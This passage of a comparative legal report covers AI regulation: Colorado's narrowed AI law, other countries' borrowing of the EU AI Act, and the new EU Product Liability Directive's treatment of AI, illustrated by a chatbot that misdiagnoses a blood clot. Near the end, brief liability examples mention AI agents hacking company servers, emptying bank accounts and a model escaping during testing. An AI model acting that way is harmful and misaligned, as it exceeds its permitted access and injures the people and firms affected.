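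Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the old statute and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What Colorado lost and kept

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists the main requirements the legislature dropped: the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general. The new law also exempts many businesses that use automated decisions.

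The new law does more for people after a decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its requirements. An employer whose software materially influences its hiring must say so beforehand. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can ask it to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision, to the extent that is "commercially reasonable". The developer must give the employer documents about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits.

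An applicant would therefore be more likely to discover that software had ranked her, but nobody has to check the software for bias before she applies. She cannot sue under the new law, though she can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court would then divide liability between the developer and the employer according to fault, and neither could use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it had committed itself.

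Colorado's new law is not secure yet. Weiser scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold because of xAI's case. Business groups have asked Weiser to revisit the rules and allow more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

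The legislature removed the most European parts and relied more on lawsuits, which could suggest that a common-law state rejected a civil-law transplant. What survived also has American roots, since federal credit laws have required lenders to notify people about adverse decisions since the 1970s. This fits what Berkowitz and colleagues found, that legal borrowing works better when the ideas are already familiar.

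But Colorado also dropped the duty of reasonable care, a standard common-law lawyers know well. If legal tradition had decided the matter, that duty should have been the easiest part to keep. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation: legislators were worried about overregulation and under pressure from Washington, and EU negotiators had just agreed to delay their own high-risk rules. The EU, whose members are mostly civil-law countries, and Colorado, a common-law state, thus retreated from similar duties in the same month. Colorado's experience is better evidence that these duties are hard to put into practice anywhere than that they clash with common law.

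### Canada, Vietnam and Brazil

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a wider privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined in later regulations, so it was unclear which systems it covered until ministers proposed a list more than a year later. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed in January 2025, and a new AI minister later said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada's mix of common and civil law could have made it a useful test, but its Parliament never voted on the final text.

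Vietnam moved much faster. It adopted AI provisions as part of a digital industry law in June 2025, then on 10 December passed a full AI law to replace them. The earlier provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 and were in force for two months before the new law took effect on 1 March. The new law sorts systems into three risk levels and gives those already in use at least a year to comply. It is too early to tell how officials will apply it.

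Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that sorts AI systems into excessive-risk, high-risk and lower-risk. Unlike South Korea's act, it explicitly gives rights to people affected by AI. Anda Bologa of CEPA notes that industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the bill reached the lower house. It was still there in spring 2026.

### Counting the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world. It can occur when companies follow EU rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running several, or when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

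Governments have copied the AI Act much less than its supporters hoped. Apart from Peru, whose ability to enforce its AI laws is doubtful, Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill has since died. Bologa did not count South Korea's act as a close copy because it has no bans, no compulsory outside checks and only small fines. Park's broader definition includes any horizontal AI law, and by spring 2026 three countries outside the EU had one in force: Peru, South Korea and Vietnam. Norway is also adopting the AI Act, but through its membership of the European Economic Area, which ties it to much EU law.

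| Borrower | What it took from the EU | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Horizontal law; duties for a high-risk category | Protects users, bans nothing | In force, under repair |
| Vietnam | Risk levels | Three levels | In force |
| Brazil | Risk levels | Rights for affected people | Passed by the Senate only |
| Canada | Regulation by risk | Left "high-impact" undefined at first | Lapsed |
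| Colorado | High-risk category; separate duties for developers and deployers | Added reasonable care | Repealed before it took effect |

Bologa's article collects several explanations for the low count. The AI Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even European lawyers find hard to follow. It also imposes costs on companies before they have sold anything, and many governments expect AI to do more good than harm.

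EU data protection law, which many countries have copied, suggests two further reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 built on a directive from 1995, so foreign legislators could see two decades of practice. Copying it could also bring a benefit, because European companies can send personal data freely to any country that the Commission decides protects it adequately. South Korea obtained such a decision in 2021. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable benefit, and those that copied it had to do so before its high-risk rules had applied to anyone.

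The effect on companies may be stronger for frontier models. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so a safety test it runs for the AI Office will usually cover the model it sells elsewhere. But companies can still keep a model out of the EU, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a new model that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty. Because the EU's Code of Practice drew on frameworks that developers had already written, it is also hard to tell how much the EU has changed their behaviour worldwide.

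### Why some borrowings lasted

The outcomes split by legal tradition. Peru, South Korea and Vietnam, all civil-law countries, still have their laws, while Colorado, the only common-law borrower, repealed its statute. But four cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, and other differences explain the two best-documented ones more directly.

South Korea's act had a powerful supporter in the science ministry, which had spent years on it and gained authority from it. When companies complained, the ministry could soften the act by decree without asking the Assembly. Colorado's governor, by contrast, backed a federal ban on state AI laws, and the attorney general who was supposed to enforce the state's statute called it "really problematic". Colorado officials had some power to write rules, but the state's leaders looked for a solution from the legislature, which could repeal the law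 as well as amend it.

Both borrowers also copied the EU's duties without its standards bodies and independent testing organisations. South Korea used ministry guidelines instead, and Colorado planned to use rules that its attorney general never adopted. Most of the European standards were late, so neither had a complete set of requirements to copy. According to the Korean guideline on impact assessments, officials will revise it once the EU publishes its template.

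The provisions that needed little of this support lasted best. Colorado kept the duty to notify rejected applicants, which requires no technical standard. South Korea's frontier rule applies to so few companies that a ministry can deal with each one individually.

Whether a borrowed risk category stays in law is also a poor measure of success. South Korea kept its high-impact category but gave job applicants almost no protection under it. Colorado repealed its high-risk category, but job applicants there should receive a notice, an explanation and a chance of human review from January if the courts let the new law take effect.

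## American product liability in European law

European lawmakers have borrowed from the United States too. The EU's law on defective products goes back to a rule that California judges made in the 1960s. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to enact a new version that explicitly covers AI.

### From a California court to Brussels

In the early 1940s a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress in California. The state's highest court upheld her award in 1944, inferring from the explosion that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the manufacturer liable even without carelessness. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while the victim may face ruin.

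Traynor's view prevailed two decades later in *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping wood on a power tool his wife had given him when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Traynor wrote for a unanimous court that a manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product injures someone.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, included a similar rule in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts in 1965. A Restatement sets out case law in numbered sections, much like a code, but it isn't binding until a court adopts it, as most state courts soon did with section 402A. European drafters could therefore study a judge-made rule in a short text instead of hundreds of cases.

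European lawmakers had an urgent reason to look at American product liability law. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in the late 1950s, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and their parents struggled to prove negligence. The Commission proposed strict liability in 1976, and the Council adopted Directive 85/374 in 1985. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then passes its own statute. Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, which is close to the consumer expectations test in American law. Britain enacted the rule in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Germany followed in 1989, and France added it to its civil code in 1998, a decade late.

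Civil-law judges had already moved partway in the same direction. In a 1968 case about chickens that had died after a vaccination, Germany's highest civil court required the vaccine's manufacturer to prove that it had not been careless. In a statement to the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner credits that decision with founding product liability law in Germany.

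### Why the same rule led to fewer lawsuits

The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the Directive reported 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, which is about 47 a year across the EU, or fewer than two per country. American federal courts alone usually received tens of thousands of product liability suits a year in that period. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many European claims end in unrecorded settlements and thousands of American suits can concern one drug or implant, but no plausible correction would close it.

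The comparative lawyer Mathias Reimann argued in 2003 that product liability rules had become similar around the world but litigation had not. He attributed the difference to the surrounding legal system. American claimants can get evidence from the company through pre-trial discovery, and a jury may then award millions for pain and suffering. Continental courts traditionally gave claimants much less access to evidence, and judges set the damages. Public health systems also pay most Europeans' medical bills, so an injured person has less need to sue.

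Lawyers' fees make low damages matter even more. Suppose a case costs each side 150,000, in dollars or euros. In California, the injured person might win $2 million, and her lawyer takes a third of any award and nothing if she loses. The lawyer breaks even if her chance of winning is 22.5%. In a European country where the loser pays both sides' costs, the same injury might bring €200,000. She gains €200,000 if she wins and loses €300,000 if she doesn't, so suing makes financial sense only if her chance of winning is above 60%. The American fee arrangement would not help her either, because a third of €200,000 is far less than the lawyer would spend.

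England helps test whether legal tradition explains any of this, because it has the common law and fairly broad disclosure of documents. Yet on product liability it has looked more like Germany than California. Its courts decided only a handful of reported cases in the 1987 Act's first decade. Judges, not juries, normally set the damages, and official guidelines put pain and suffering for even the worst injuries at around £500,000. Losing claimants also long had to pay the winner's costs.

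### What the new Directive changes for AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaced the 1985 text. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules.

Article 4 defines software as a product. Under the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's final text (2024), this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. European legislators have therefore settled by statute a question that courts in Hangzhou and Florida answered differently. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

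Article 7 keeps the old test for whether a product is defective, which is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, but requires courts to consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so a developer can release an improved model without conceding that the old one was dangerous.

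The 1985 rules generally judged a product as it was when the manufacturer put it into circulation. In a statement to the Bundestag, the law professor Martin Schmidt-Kessel describes the new directive as abolishing this "factory gate principle". Under Article 11 of the new directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that a software defect arose after release if the software was still within its control. It is also liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A company that hosts its own chatbot controls it for as long as the service runs.

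Under Article 9, once a claimant has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and must be able to protect trade secrets.

Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it adds several presumptions that the defendant can rebut:

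- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions. The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, which would have pleased Gladys Escola.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
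- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works in order to show the difficulty.

The last presumption matters most in countries with a demanding standard of proof. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, whereas an American jury only has to find it more likely than not. For complex products, the presumption's "likely" standard brings the German claimant much closer to the American position.

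The presumption based on safety requirements connects the Directive to the AI Act. However, Wagner points out that a breach of safety law seems to establish a defect under Article 7, but only raises a presumption of one under Article 10. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide which reading applies.

Manufacturers keep several defences, of which the development-risk defence is the most relevant to frontier AI. It protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer might invoke the defence for a capability that no existing test could reveal. But the relevant period includes the time when the product is within the manufacturer's control, so the developer of a hosted model cannot rely on the defence once published research has made the defect discoverable. Wagner knows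 of no manufacturer that has succeeded with the equivalent defence in Germany in 40 years.

### A patient in Munich

Suppose an American company releases a health chatbot in January 2027. A woman in Munich describes a swollen, painful calf, and the chatbot tells her she has strained a muscle. She actually has a blood clot, which travels to her lungs and nearly kills her.

Her first problem is that the Directive covers software but not information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner would treat a chatbot's medical advice the same way, however serious the error or the injury.

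On that reading, strict liability would cover AI in cars and surgical robots but seldom a system that only produces text. The recitals partly support the opposite reading. They treat AI systems as products without excluding chatbots, and their examples of excluded content are media files, e-books and source code. Unlike an e-book, a chatbot can ask about symptoms and compose a reply. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst urged the Bundestag to clarify that "software" includes digital products as defined in German consumer law, partly to protect children.

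The patient should therefore base her claim on the chatbot's design. She could argue that a health chatbot ought to recognise the warning signs of a clot and send the user to a doctor, and that this one had no such safeguard. A lawyer in San Francisco would make much the same argument, because the judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas expressed in it.

If the court accepts it, the patient can sue the developer and, under Article 8, the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. Wagner warns that representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and may have little money, and suggests requiring them to carry insurance. The patient then shows the court her chat logs and medical records and asks for the developer's safety tests. If these show that the chatbot missed clots in 30% of trials, that would be strong evidence of a defect.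 A doctor can testify that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the embolism. The developer's remaining argument would be that she would have ignored advice to see a doctor.

| Stage | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Yes, but its advice may be excluded information | No binding appeal decision |
| Evidence | Court orders relevant material from the defendant | Broad document requests, questioning under oath and demands to third parties |
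| Proving a defective design | Showing that a defect is likely is enough if proof is excessively difficult | If she proves the design caused the harm, the company must justify it |
| Unknown risks | Development-risk defence, which the company must prove | For a missing warning, she must show the risk was known or knowable |
| Who decides | Judges | Usually a jury |
| Damages | Compensation only, with modest sums for pain | Compensation, with no general cap on pain and suffering; punitive damages for conscious disregard of safety |
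| Legal costs | Loser pays, largely on a statutory scale | Each side pays its own lawyer, often from the award |

The Munich claimant may well have the better substantive law, because a statute makes software a product and no appeals court can overturn that. But the Californian is more likely to find a lawyer who will pay for the case.

### Late and uneven national laws

Unlike the AI Act, the Directive binds companies in a member state only once that state writes it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

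Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline. The Commission can open proceedings against late governments. In September it gave countries that had missed deadlines for other directives two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

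Those proceedings do little to help someone injured in the meantime. A claimant cannot enforce an unimplemented directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, but Austria's 1988 statute defines a product as a physical thing, and a court could hardly extend that definition to a cloud chatbot. The claimant might instead sue the Austrian state for failing to implement the directive, but recovering hospital costs this way would be slow.

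Article 3 forbids member states to offer more or less protection than the Directive unless the Directive says otherwise, but differences have still appeared. Finland still does not allow the development-risk defence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Danish courts could order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's draft limits orders to how the company presents existing evidence and does not allow fines to enforce them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden sees the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although EU legislators said they wanted to avoid that. Nobody has defined how "plausible" a claim must be before a court orders disclosure.

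Legal tradition has affected the drafting. The Directive begins with a list of 18 definitions. Wagner praises the German government's bill for breaking up that list and opening with the rule on liability, as German private-law statutes usually do. Hungary put its version of the Directive in its Civil Code. Schmidt-Kessel wanted Germany to do the same, but the government preferred a separate statute. These are differences in arrangement, and a patient in Budapest should have much the same rights as one in Munich.

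Britain, which left the EU in 2020, still has its 1987 Act. The Law Commission of England and Wales has begun reviewing it, partly because of doubts about software and AI. Ireland, also a common-law country, has to adopt the new Directive because it is in the EU, so its law will differ from Britain's on this point despite their shared tradition.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the directive on products. It would have applied to fault-based claims and left each country's definition of fault mostly unchanged, but made it easier for claimants to prove their cases. Courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some circumstances courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

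A job applicant who suspected that ranking software had marked her down for being a woman, for example, would still have had to prove a relevant breach of duty, such as the vendor's failure to carry out the checks for bias in training data that the AI Act requires. If that failure had probably influenced the ranking, and she had been denied the job because of it, the court could have presumed that the failure caused the ranking.

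The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw the proposal. In Wagner's view, ordinary national tort law can balance free expression against privacy and reputation, but a test based on defects cannot.

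Several kinds of claim therefore depend on national law:

- Discrimination, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation and purely financial loss, unless they result from an injury or damage that the product rules cover.
- Damage to property used only for work, or to any data used for work. A company whose servers an AI agent has hacked cannot use the Directive at all, since only natural persons can claim.
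- Claims against a hospital, employer or other business that uses AI carelessly but did not make it.
- Harm from a model that its developer has neither placed on the market nor put into service in the EU, including one that escapes during testing in California.
- Harmful advice, if Wagner's reading of the Directive is correct.

The results will differ even among civil-law countries. France's general article on fault covers purely financial loss, whereas the main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property. A hacked company might therefore recover its lost revenue more easily in France than in Germany.

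*On the Distinction Between Tort-Based and Risk-Based AI Regulation* (Rizzo and Hassan, 2025) recommends that both the EU and the United States impose strict liability on those who use AI. This would help a patient whose hospital relied on a faulty system, but it could also deter hospitals from using systems that are safer than doctors alone.

Break-ins by AI agents this summer have revived the argument over liability. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 AI amendments, replied that the AI Act was enough. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, has taken a similar position on AI agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But if an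 agent emptied someone's bank account, the Commission could fine its developer under the AI Act without compensating the victim.

### How much of the American system Europe now has

German commentators have warned that the disclosure rules will import American-style discovery. Wagner considers the complaint too late, since the EU has already made that choice. The change is also smaller than the warning suggests, because the Directive gives claimants no right to evidence from third parties, such as the safety authorities to which manufacturers report problems, and does not require countries to let lawyers question engineers under oath. Reed Smith notes that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, which may leave companies more exposed in this respect than they are in America.

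The new right to disclosure is also oddly narrow. A German claimant can use it under the product liability statute but apparently not in an ordinary negligence claim over the same chatbot. Someone injured by a careless driver can't use it either. Wagner calls this piecemeal approach absurd and wants one disclosure rule for all private lawsuits.

Disclosure alone would not make many more cases worth bringing. If it cut the European claimant's own costs in the earlier example from €150,000 to €100,000, the chance of winning she needs would fall only from 60% to about 56%. The presumptions might raise her chance above 56%, but only in a fairly strong case.

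Joint lawsuits could change the calculation far more. If ten people with the same injury shared those costs equally, each would risk €25,000 to gain €200,000, and the case would be worth bringing if the chance of winning were just over 11%. Since 2023, EU law has required every member state to let approved organisations bring representative actions for consumers, and Jones Day expects these actions and outside investment in lawsuits to increase litigation. But claims over chatbot injuries are hard to combine, because users harmed by the same defective design may have different medical histories, and the court might have to examine causation separately for each.

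Europe has adopted part of the American system for gathering evidence and a cautious form of group litigation, but not America's juries, large awards or usual fee arrangements. The new rules should help most where injuries are serious, similar and easy to trace to one product. A single user with a moderate injury may still be unable to afford a strict liability claim.
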